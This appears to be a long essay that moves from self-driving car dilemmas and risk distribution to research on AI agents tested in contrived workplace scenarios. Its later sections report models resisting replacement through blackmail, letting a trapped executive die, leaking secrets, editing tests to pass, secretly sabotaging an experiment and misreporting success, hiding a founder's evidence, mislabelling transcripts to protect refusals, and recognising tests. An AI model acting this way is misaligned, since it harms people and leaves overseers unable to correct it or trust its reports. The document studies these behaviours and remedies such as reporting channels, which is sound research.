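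Basl and Behrends note that self-driving cars rely on machine learning. Developers influence what a car does in an emergency by choosing its training examples, and examples of one situation affect its behaviour in others. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to train the car only on ordinary driving, so that it avoids emergencies, while the other wants to devote half the training data to unavoidable accidents. The first replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving, and so put it into such accidents more often.

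In an invented example, the first programmer's fleet gets into ten forced choices a year and kills an average of 1.5 people in each, or 15 in all. The second programmer's cars choose better and kill only one person each time, but they get into 18 forced choices a year, so they kill 18. The principle of saving the most lives favours the first fleet, even though its cars sometimes hit the larger group. Even if a developer adopted that principle because of a trolley case, they should not copy the verdict from that case.

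This argument supports the testing claim better than the rarity of dilemmas does, because it explains why training cars for the last second before a collision could do harm. But it depends on how that training affects the cars' other behaviour, which Basl and Behrends do not try to establish. If the second programmer's cars got into 12 forced choices instead of 18, they would kill fewer people than the first programmer's. Developers can also put emergency behaviour into a separate module that takes over only when a collision is unavoidable, which would weaken the trade-off. Each team would have to measure the effect of the training on its own system.

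### Small risks on every trip

A designer can distribute harm without any car ever facing a dramatic choice. Imagine a fleet that passes between a cyclist and another car 100 million times a year. When the fleet's cars keep to the middle of the gap, they hit ten cyclists and ten cars a year. Moving 20 cm towards the other car halves the first number and doubles the second. Collisions rise from 20 to 25, but if one in five collisions with a cyclist is fatal and one in 100 with a car, deaths fall from 2.1 to 1.2. People in the other cars now have twice as many collisions, and nobody has asked them. (These numbers are invented too.)

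Some philosophers and psychologists call this a *statistical* dilemma. The choice is forced at the level of the fleet, because every position in the lane will eventually lead to someone being injured. Speed and following distance involve the same kind of choice. Driving more slowly reduces the overall risk, but at any given speed the designer still has to choose a position in the lane. Engineers who use upstream measures therefore still have to decide whom to expose to harm, but they do so earlier, when the victims are unknown and the risk to each is small.

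In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) proposes treating these decisions with the methods other industries use for radiation or floods. The analyst adds up the risks of each option and compares the totals. Goodall uses an example from a Google patent, in which a car could move into the left lane to see a traffic light hidden by the truck ahead. The patent assigns 100,000 points to hitting a pedestrian and multiplies this by a probability of 0.001%, which gives a risk of one point. A car approaching from behind adds three points, and four other dangers bring the total to eight. The car should move only if seeing the light is worth more than eight points.

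We can also price the slower approach to parked vans with the American government figures that Goodall cites, $9.4 million for a prevented death and $13.30 for an hour of travel time. In the fault tree example, slowing down added about 22 hours of travel, worth roughly $290, for each forced choice it prevented. That cost is justified if at least one in 32,000 of those forced choices would have been fatal. If pedestrians stepped out a hundred times less often, the threshold would be about one in 320, and collisions at 32 km/h are probably still fatal at least that often.

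The method is transparent, since investigators can look up the numbers after a crash, but Goodall gives several reasons not to rely on the total alone. Another patent describes a car that moves away from a truck and closer to a small car because hitting the small car would do less damage. Over millions of miles, this transfers crashes from truck drivers to drivers of small cars, who have not consented. If the car also keeps a longer distance behind heavy vehicles, owners of light, cheap ones may be hit more often. And a car that always minimises harm would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, penalising riders for wearing helmets. Goodall also warns that the value of a statistical life is meant for comparing safety measures, not as a price for killing someone, so he suggests the weight of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more certain.

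Krügel and Uhl asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to make such a choice. Participants saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it sideways in 99 steps. The researchers told them that a collision was very unlikely, that it became more likely as the gap narrowed, and that it would kill everyone involved. The middle position minimised the number of collisions. With one person in each neighbouring car, participants put the self-driving car almost exactly there. With five people on one side and one on the other, they moved it about ten steps towards the single person, accepting more collisions to endanger fewer people.

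Participants made much the same choice when told to imagine themselves inside the car, although moving off the middle increased their own risk. Earlier surveys in which deaths were certain had found that people want to ride in cars that protect their passengers no matter what. People may be more generous when the risks are small, or they may find it easy to be generous when they are only moving a slider. The result at least suggests that answers to trolley cases do not predict what people want on an ordinary trip.

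Official advice has moved in the same direction. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) advised the European Commission that it may be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. They would consider the car's behaviour ethical if it results from a continuous distribution of risk that aims at safety and at equality between categories of road users. Bonnefon, who chaired the group, had also worked on the Moral Machine.

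Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023), at the Technical University of Munich, turned this advice into software in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*. Several times a second, a planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and picks the one with the lowest score. For each path, theirs estimates every road user's probability of a collision and likely harm. The score takes account of overall risk, equal treatment, priority for the worst-off and responsibility, and the planner also sets a maximum acceptable risk. They tested it in 2,000 simulated scenarios.

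These principles can disagree, as a made-up choice between three paths shows.

| Path | Risk to cyclist | Risk to other driver | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 14 | 0 |

Path A has the lowest total, path B is best for whoever is worst off, and path C is the most equal. But path C is worse for both people than path B, so equality cannot be the only aim. The planner needs weights for these principles, and simulation cannot supply them.

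Later work has tried to obtain weights from data or build penalties for harm into training. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a driving system with a penalty that combines collision probability and severity of harm, and tested it on recorded traffic. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, had 89 Dutch students make 24 choices each between two actions and a status quo option. They calculated how much weight the students gave to six attributes, including physical harm, legality and the victim's responsibility. The resulting formula predicted about 64% of the choices, compared with a third for random guessing among the three options. Another of the six attributes is how much of a full life the victim has already had, so the method can produce a precise weight for a factor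 that German rule 9 prohibits a car from considering.

### A duty to arrange things better

In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), the American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus took a position between engineers who talk as if a dilemma that could have been prevented were not real and philosophers who talk as if prevention were irrelevant. She argued that a sound set of moral rules can require two incompatible actions, whereas many philosophers had held that anyone who faces a dilemma must have bad rules or have overlooked a ranking among them. If two identical twins are in danger and I can save only one, a single rule creates the conflict, so ranking the rules cannot remove it.

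Marcus compared moral rules to the rules of a silly card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when a red ace meets a black two, but if the deck is suitably arranged, the players can finish the game without such a pair coming up. She called rules consistent if there is some possible world in which everyone can obey all of them. They may still conflict in ours, and someone who can save only one of two twins still has reason to regret not saving the other. She concluded that we have a second-order duty to conduct our lives and arrange our institutions so that our obligations conflict as little as possible.

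Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel (2012) applied the idea to technology in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*. They describe someone with more obligations than he can meet at once as morally overloaded. Innovation can help by expanding what people can do. A city may have to choose between safety and privacy if its cameras record everyone, but cameras that restrict who can see the recordings may provide enough of both. The parked-van case is a conflict between protecting pedestrians and letting people travel at a reasonable speed. A roadside sensor that told the car whether anyone was behind the van would reduce that conflict, although the city would then be monitoring its pavements and might have to do more to protect privacy.

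Marcus's argument gives the engineering answer a moral basis that Chatham's remark lacked. Engineers have a duty to remove dilemmas because dilemmas are real and leave somebody wronged. For the same reason, people must still decide what to do when prevention has failed. The duty also does not specify how much prevention is enough. A city could remove nearly all conflicts between cars and pedestrians by banning cars, but we cannot determine from Marcus's principle alone whether the loss of transport would create worse conflicts elsewhere.

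### Rules for the choices that are left

The German ethics commission put prevention first in rule 5 and used rules 7 to 9 for the cases that prevention does not eliminate. Rule 7 gives human life priority, so a car must accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to people. Under rule 8, nobody can standardise a genuine choice between one life and another, or program it so that it is beyond ethical question. A programmer has to write a general rule in advance, without knowing the particular circumstances that a court can weigh when deciding whether to excuse a driver.

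Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but under the same rule general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The last two provisions seem to conflict. The commission's explanation is that before anyone knows who will be in danger, a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest. This reasoning fits statistical dilemmas well, but it fits less well where the same people are regularly worse off, like the drivers of small cars in Goodall's example.

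Awad and colleagues warned that rule 9 clashes with the strong public preference for saving children, and predicted a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. Bigman and Gray's results make the clash look smaller, since most people chose to disregard age when they had that option. Following the rule also requires less technology, because the car does not need a sensor to detect age.

Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving made part of this binding. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must give the highest priority to human life. If every option endangers human lives, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. A car that could continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping somewhere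 suitable.

The act does not specify whether a car may hit one person to avoid five. Paulo and colleagues consider the German rules on dilemmas still ambiguous. They say that under a conservative reading of criminal law, killing one person to save another is excusable only for someone whose own life is at stake. A car would then have to let both groups die even if it could save one. They consider this a serious drawback of keeping the law blameless, because traffic, unlike shipwreck, is part of daily life.

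Gerdes and other researchers at Stanford and Ford look for the answer in ordinary traffic law. Drivers already owe each other a duty of care, and courts have long decided what it requires when somebody else makes a mistake. Like Gerdes' rule about the person who created the conflict, this duty does not require a car to compare victims. The approach is more flexible than the ranking Gerdes and Thornton proposed in 2015, which put avoiding pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Goodall objected that a car bound by such a ranking might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle instead of braking and accepting a mild collision. A standard of reasonable care would rule that out, but engineers would have to define "reasonable" in numbers.

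Traffic law gives less guidance when nobody is at fault, as when a tree falls into the road. It may also count against the car beside the van, even if the pedestrian stepped out carelessly, because drivers generally have a legal duty to adapt their speed to what they can see. If 50 km/h was too fast for that street, driving at that speed was a breach of the duty of care before the pedestrian appeared, and a court would consider the car's speed as well as its steering.

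## Experiments that leave an AI model only bad options

Researchers can test an AI model by writing a situation in which every way of completing a task does harm. They run it a hundred times with fictional victims and count the outcomes, then change one earlier condition and repeat the test. A court can ask how fast the car was going before it reached the van, but it can't rerun the accident at a lower speed. Some of these experiments remove a model's acceptable options and others restore one, so they test the prevention claim more directly than an accident report can.

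Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known of these experiments in June 2025. Its researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played "Alex", an agent that read all the email at a fictional company and could send messages without anyone's approval. In the main scenario, Alex learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle was having an affair. In most versions, Alex also learned that Kyle was about to have it shut down. The researchers wanted to know whether Alex would threaten to expose the affair.

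### How Anthropic built the dilemma

The researchers varied two possible motives. One was a threat, with emails announcing that a new model would replace Alex later that day. The other was a conflict between Alex's instructions, which gave it the primary goal of serving American interests, and emails that showed the company turning towards a "global perspective". Some runs had both motives, some had one, and a control condition had neither.

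The researchers also removed the honest alternatives. The emails implied that employees had tried to change Kyle's mind and failed, so appealing to him looked pointless. The chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach. The people next in line for Kyle's job shared his views, so getting him fired would not help.

Anthropic calls a setup that leaves a model only bad options a "binary dilemma" and gives two reasons for using it. Without an easy way out, nearly all of a model's misbehaviour would be of one kind, which is easier to track. The researchers could then compare its rate across many models. Philippa Foot gave the driver in her tram thought experiment only two tracks for a similar reason.

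The researchers also kept rewriting the prompts to make two models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, misbehave more often. The results therefore show what models do in a situation selected for bad behaviour, and can't be used to estimate how often an email agent would blackmail anyone at work. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

### What the 2025 models did

In a second scenario, Alex had access to a military contractor's confidential blueprints and received an email from a competitor asking for them. The table shows how often some of the models took the harmful action, as a percentage of 100 runs.

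| Model | Blackmail, with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaking blueprints, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. With both motives present, blackmail rates ranged from 0% for Llama 4 Maverick to 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A small addition to the prompt raised Llama's rate to 12%, and the same model leaked blueprints in nearly half its runs.

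In the control condition, which removed both motives, no model blackmailed Kyle, and the only misbehaviour was one leak by Llama 4 Maverick in 100 runs. This strongly supports the prevention claim. Removing only one motive was much less reliable. Without the goal conflict, GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing, but Claude Opus 4 still did it in 86% of runs. A company can avoid giving its agent a strong political goal, but guaranteeing that an agent with access to all the company's email never reads about its own replacement is harder.

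The wording of the goal mattered too. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals that conflicted with the company's plans. It leaked the blueprints in 84% of runs when told to put individual autonomy first, and in 2% when told to let ethical principles guide all decisions. Instructions that included an explicit ban on using personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate only from 96% to 37%. Such instructions work like warnings, the lowest of the engineers' three ranks of safety measures. Anthropic also recommends higher-ranked measures, such as requiring human approval for irreversible actions and limiting what an agent can read.

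In another experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test or in real use. In 500 runs, it called the situation real 107 times and a test 324 times. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test. So a belief that nobody could get hurt probably doesn't fully explain the high rates in the main experiment. Anthropic cautions, however, that a model's written reasoning may not show what it believes or what produced its decision.

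### Whether the options or the model caused the harm

The models may have caused harm only because the experiments removed their other options. Anthropic's account partly supports this explanation. Models generally preferred ethical ways of reaching their goals when they had them, and real work usually offers more alternatives. The prompts also put the affair and the shutdown side by side, which Anthropic compares to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun shown on stage must eventually go off. A model that has learned to continue texts plausibly may have used the affair because the story seemed to require it.

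The other explanation is that the models lacked a disposition they should have had, to refuse to blackmail people even if that means failing at the task. Some critics of the study disputed this standard, arguing that the scenario made blackmail as attractive as possible and that many sane people would have done the same. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, agreed that many people would, but only to save themselves, and he thinks developers should almost never want Claude to act on self-preservation. He considers the blackmail indefensible in the version without a goal conflict, where the model does it purely to avoid being replaced.

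Hubinger's argument is stronger, because Alex always had the harmless option of doing nothing and letting the company replace it. In an early demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed this option and wrote that choosing it would mean failing its core mission. Unlike the car beside the van, which will probably injure someone whatever it does, an email agent can avoid injuring anyone by accepting its own shutdown. Anthropic had removed the harmless ways for Alex to reach its goal, so only an agent that treated failure as unacceptable would have been forced to cause harm.

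In a more extreme version, Kyle is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen. An automatic alert has gone to the emergency services, and Alex can cancel it. To save Kyle's life, Alex only has to leave the alert alone. Of the ten models for which Anthropic reports results, most cancelled the alert in at least half their runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94%. Anthropic calls the scenario "extremely contrived". That is a good reason not to treat the percentages as forecasts, but it doesn't explain why a model would cancel the alert and let someone die.

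If removing the good options caused the harm, restoring one should nearly eliminate it. If the models lacked a disposition to avoid harm, training should be able to eliminate the harm without changing the scenario, and some harm should persist even when a good option is available. All of these predictions could be correct. In a fault tree, "no harmless way to reach the goal" and "a model willing to do harm" would be inputs to the same AND gate, so removing either would prevent the blackmail.

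### A more ordinary office

One critic found the original story too bizarre to correspond to any real danger and rewrote it to resemble something that might happen in a company. In the new story, the company was making a routine switch from Claude Opus 4 to an OpenAI model in one product feature, with a less rushed schedule and more professional staff. The critic counted one case of blackmail in 30 runs across three versions. The rewrite may have unintentionally lowered that number by making it less clear that only the executive was available to make a decision.

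The critic still found the results more alarming than Anthropic's. The model accepted the switch in only about half the runs. In others it told colleagues about the affair or invented technical reasons why the change was unsafe, and its reasoning often described the switch as its own death. Making the scenario more realistic had nearly eliminated the blackmail, but the model still often misbehaved in ways that a count of blackmail alone would not have included.

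The critic then deleted a passage from the instructions that told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The self-preserving behaviour disappeared in all ten runs of the version that the critic tried first. A developer could easily have included that passage without expecting any harm, so deleting it is a good example of a simple upstream fix. But the same deletion did not stop the blackmail in Anthropic's original scenario. With such small samples, we can conclude at most that the passage contributed in some situations.

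### Newer models in the same scenario

Developers can also change the model instead of the scenario. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had completed this evaluation without blackmailing anyone. Anthropic attributes the earlier blackmail to its safety training for Claude 4, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools and so taught the model little about how to behave as an agent.

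In the longer *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to do harm in situations much like those in three tests. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the harmful act was wrong, the rate fell to about 3%. In another set of examples, a human user faced an ethical problem and the model gave advice, so the model itself faced no dilemma. These examples worked as well as the best of the closely matched ones and used one twenty-eighth as much text.

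These results favour the explanation that the model lacked a disposition, because the researchers changed only the model. In a transcript from the blackmail test, a model trained on the advice examples considers five options, including blackmail, and decides to let the shutdown go ahead, an option Claude Opus 4 also had.

Part of the researchers' explanation also fits the artefact account. They think a model without suitable training treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as AIs do in science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the agent in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced one experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

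The perfect scores are weaker evidence for some models than for others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on near-copies of the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Anthropic withheld Haiku 4.5's full results for these scenarios because the model so often said that it was in a test, according to the system card published with the model and quoted by the developer Simon Willison. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

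Independent reruns have also found improvement, though not in every model. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios and found no harmful acts in 48 runs. A true rate of up to about 6% could still produce that result, and the paper calls for harder, less widely known scenarios. In a larger 2026 rerun of 22 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never blackmailed anyone, even when told that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 resorted to blackmail in 94% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 95%. All these models were missing much the same options, so the large differences in their behavior must come from the models themselves.

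### Putting an option back

Francesca Gomez tested the opposite change, keeping the models as they were and adding an acceptable option. Her organisation, Wiser Human, borrowed the idea from companies' precautions against disloyal employees. A company with a grievance procedure does not have to rely entirely on its staff's good character. In 2025 Gomez gave the agent in Anthropic's blackmail scenario a comparable channel for escalating problems. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) reports that, across ten models, harmful acts fell from 38.73% of runs to 1.21%. The most effective measure in the 2025 study reduced blackmail to 0.85%.

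This is what the artefact account predicts. But Wiser Human wanted the safe alternative to be useful to the agent as well, so the result does not show that the models had become willing to accept replacement. An agent that cares only about survival might report its shutdown for the same reason it would otherwise blackmail Kyle.

A reporting channel is a guard, so it has to work when an agent needs it. If the channel were down one time in ten, and agents behaved at those times as they did with no channel, the rate of harmful acts would be 0.9 × 1.21% + 0.1 × 38.73%, or about 5%. That is about four times the rate with a channel that always works. Most of the harmful acts would happen while the channel was down, when only the model's own disposition could prevent them.

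Other researchers have tried the same remedy on tasks that no honest agent can complete. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written specifications. A program that follows the specification fails such a test, so any model that passes must have cheated, for example by editing the test. In one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and its o3 model 49%. When the models could end the run by submitting a phrase that asked for human help, cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

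The instructions in this experiment were based on a strict version that told models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. But the software kept prompting for further attempts after a failure, so a model that had stopped and explained still had to continue. The new phrase let a model end the run. For the two OpenAI models, this evidently helped much more than permission to stop.

### A reporting channel and a written policy

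Gomez's 2026 study separates the effect of an option from the effect of a rule, using nine programming problems with defective tests. Several of the problems allow any valid answer, but their tests accept only one, so a correct program can fail. A run counted as cheating if the agent wrote expected answers directly into its program or edited the test files. An honest agent could submit a correct program and let it fail.

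Some agents had a tool for telling a human reviewer what the problem was, what they had tried and what the reviewer should look at. Some had a written policy that prohibited various forms of cheating. Others had both or neither. Eight models from five developers attempted each problem five times under each condition, for 360 runs per condition.

| Share of runs with cheating | No policy | Policy |
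|---|---|---|
| **No reporting channel** | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| **Reporting channel** | 15.0% | 5.3% |

The policy reduced cheating more than the channel did. The channel alone left about 64% of the original cheating, and the policy alone left about 41%. If their effects were independent, the two together would leave about 26%, which is a cheating rate of 6.2%. The actual rate with both was close to this, at 5.3%, so neither measure made the other redundant. A brief instruction in the prompt, with no channel or policy document, reduced the rate only to 16.9%.

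The solve rate matters because an agent could avoid cheating by reporting every difficult problem and solving nothing. The agents solved 50.6% of the problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both, according to checks that did not rely on the defective tests. Gomez found no significant loss for any model, although her data cannot rule out an overall loss of about five percentage points. The cost per run did not change detectably either.

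Agents used the channel in 59 of the 360 runs where they had no policy, and in 95 of the runs where they did. They did not cheat in 152 of these 154 runs. But the agents that reported a problem may have been the ones that would have behaved well anyway, so the fall in the overall cheating rate is better evidence that the channel changed what agents did.

The reports were also useful, since 153 of the 154 correctly identified the defect. Agents could have mentioned the defect in their final answers all along, but they often didn't, even when they had noticed a problem. Across all 1,800 runs, including those with the brief instruction, agents raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or comments in 797 runs, but in their final answers in only 213. Some of the tasks behind the Hugging Face break-in may have been broken too, and with prompt reports like these, OpenAI's staff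 would have known which ones to check.

### The limits of Gomez's experiment

The experiment used only nine problems, and the results varied widely between them. Without either measure, cheating ranged from 2.5% of runs on one problem to 77.5% on another. Because repeated attempts at the same problem tend to turn out alike, Gomez calculates that for comparisons between problems, the 360 runs in each condition carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. All nine problems came from the same collection of programming puzzles, so the exact percentages may not apply to other kinds of work.

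Six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely when they had both the channel and the policy. All 19 remaining cases came from two Google models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cheating runs fell from 25 out of 45 to 11, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 11 to 8. Flash cheated slightly more often with either measure alone than with neither, but the difference was only two or three runs and could be chance. Gomez cannot tell whether the two models' training or something else about them explains the remaining cheating.

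She also excluded six models because they cheated in fewer than 8% of runs to begin with, so the starting rate of 23.6% is not an average for current models.

A more serious difficulty for the artefact account is that the reporting channel came with advice. Agents with the channel also read that reporting a problem is "always preferable to gaming the tests", and in the combined condition the instructions added that reporting would not count as failing to complete the task. A developer who only wants less cheating can copy both the channel and the instructions. Testing whether the lack of a reporting option caused the cheating would require a version that describes the channel neutrally, as Gomez recognises.

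### Harm when refusal was possible

Newer work looks at what models do when they could refuse. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe four kinds of misbehaviour in simulated workplaces. They searched for such cases, and they warn that the rates of misbehaviour partly reflect which models they used while adjusting each scenario.

In one scenario, an AI agent at a research laboratory objects to an experiment that will remove part of another model's ability to describe its own internal states. The project lead has overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11. In the transcript the researchers describe, it replaced the data for the intervention with zeros and then reported a successful run. Ten of the other models never interfered secretly in 200 total runs, although many openly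 put the experiment on hold or changed its files without permission.

In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to tidy up its files, which show a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered or created records in a way that could hide the evidence in all 20 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 13. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In a third scenario, an agent believed its company was publishing a misleading safety result. After managers overruled it and the system blocked its email to outside auditors, Claude Opus 4.5 tried another route. It helped a hesitant employee word a question about the test method, which she posted in a channel shared with safety researchers at other companies. No model leaked confidential information directly in more than three of 20 runs.

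These cases are hard to explain as artefacts of the experiment's design, because the agent could have declined to continue and told its user why. Refusing was acceptable, although it would not have stopped the laboratory's experiment or corrected the safety result. The original blackmail test also included an acceptable option that did not achieve the agent's goal.

The most direct test used models that grade other models. Lynch and colleagues showed a judge model 18 transcripts in which an AI model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model in the transcript had complied. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the researchers told the judge that developers would use transcripts with this label to train such refusals out of future models. Many Claude judges gave the wrong label. Claude Opus 4.8 was evidently choosing labels for their effect,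 because its rate of wrong labels fell from 74.4% to 3.3% when the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a "compliant" label would discourage such refusals instead.

The researchers then gave the judges a third label, with which they could decline to answer.

| Judge | Wrong label, two labels available | Wrong label, with the option to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 4.4% |
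| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 16.7% |

The missing option therefore accounts for most of the wrong labels, but not all. With the option added, about a third of Sonnet 4.6's original rate of wrong labels remained, and about a twentieth of Mythos Preview's. In those cases the judge had an honest way to avoid a result it objected to, and still gave a false answer. A company that relies on automated judges needs to know that their labels describe the transcripts accurately, even though some people may sympathise with this judge's motive, which was to protect refusals to take part in mass surveillance or distressing experiments on AI models.

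Giving the Claude judges the option to decline would have left the company with almost no usable results, because they mostly declined and never gave the correct label. Clarifying the grading rules worked better for one judge. After the researchers specified that a refusal counts as non-compliance even if the reasons for it are ethical, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 92.2% of cases when it had no option to decline. Mythos Preview more often returned no valid label, usually because it refused to take part.

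## What a contrived test says about risk in use

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, but a company that lets an agent read its email wants to know how often the agent will blackmail anyone at work. Answering that takes a multiplication like the one for cars passing parked vans:

expected cases of harm = *n* × *e* × *h*.

Here *n* is the number of times people use the agent, *e* is the exposure (the chance that the situation arises in a given use), and *h* is the chance that the agent causes harm in that situation. A contrived test estimates only *h*, because the researchers put the agent in the situation every time.

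Suppose people use such agents a billion times a year. If one use in 100 million resembles the blackmail scenario, a 96% blackmail rate gives about 10 cases a year. If one in 100,000 does, the same rate gives 9,600. Both frequencies are guesses, and the choice between them changes the result far more than any plausible error in the 96%.

The same observations could lead to very different estimates of risk. Suppose an agent learns of its replacement in one use in 1,000, finds compromising information about someone in one in 1,000, and has nobody to appeal to in one in 100. If these are independent, all three coincide once in 100 million uses. But an agent that reads all of an executive's email is more likely to find both the replacement plan and the compromising information. If a tenth of the agents that learn of their replacement also find compromising information, and a tenth of those have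 nobody to appeal to, the figure is one in 100,000. Analysts make the same error in fault trees when they treat related causes as independent.

A test without failures has the same limit. As in the calculation for cars passing vans, 300 runs without harm show with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below about 1%, but only in the situation tested.

| Cases per billion uses | Exposure of 1 in 100 million | Exposure of 1 in 100,000 |
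|---|---|---|
| Harm in 96% of encounters | about 10 | 9,600 |
| Harm in 1% of encounters | 0.1 | 100 |

So a model that passed all 300 runs could still cause ten times as much harm in a common situation as a model that nearly always fails causes in a rare one. *n* can also be very large. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that people may encounter a one-in-a-million behaviour thousands of times a day.

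### How vehicle testers recover exposure

Most simulated car journeys would be uneventful, so vehicle testers make dangerous events more common in simulation and then correct for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. Suppose recorded traffic shows that someone steps out close to the car on one passing in 10,000, and testers make it happen on one simulated passing in ten. The event is now 1,000 times too common, so each crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 simulated passings include 100 such events and 30 crashes, the estimate is 30 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or three crashes per 100,000 passings. Without the adjustment, testers would need about a million passings to see 30 crashes. (The figures are invented.)

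Each simulated event *x* gets the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p* is its frequency on the road and *q* is its frequency in the simulation. The method recovers exposure because testers can estimate *p* from recorded traffic.

Researchers have applied the same correction to language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a second model, which should produce harmful answers more often than the original, writes answers to a prompt. Each answer is weighted by the ratio of the probabilities the two models give it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the second model rarely produces a kind of failure that matters in the original, a single example can get an enormous weight and make the estimate unstable. Both methods start from a fixed prompt, so they reduce the compute needed to measure a small *h* but do not estimate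 *e*.

To estimate *e* for AI agents, a developer would need a representative record of what agents do at work and a definition of the situation precise enough to count how often it occurs. For blackmail, the developer could search its logs for agents that had compromising information when they learned they would be replaced. The count would have to include agents that did nothing harmful, because exposure covers every encounter with the situation. To test a new model in these situations, the developer would also need simulated email and files that work like real ones.

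### Forecasts from real use

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how risk grows with the number of prompts. A prompt that has produced no harmful answer so far may still have a small probability of producing one. The researchers estimated this probability for each test prompt and used the ten highest values to extrapolate how the maximum would rise as the number of prompts grew. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. The method assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution, which is not true of scenarios that researchers have rewritten until a model misbehaves.

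OpenAI replays real conversations instead of inventing prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an older model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write one instead. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and compared the counts with what happened after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

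When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with deliberately difficult prompts. But a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, did about as well overall, and replay was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories. Williams and colleagues also badly underestimated how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator and present this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most such errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers can reduce.

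OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it treats replay as an addition to contrived tests. If each use counts as one message, blackmail would be just frequent enough to measure at the higher exposure and about 500 times too rare at the lower one. Replay also uses conversations people had with an older model, and people may give a more capable model different work and more access.

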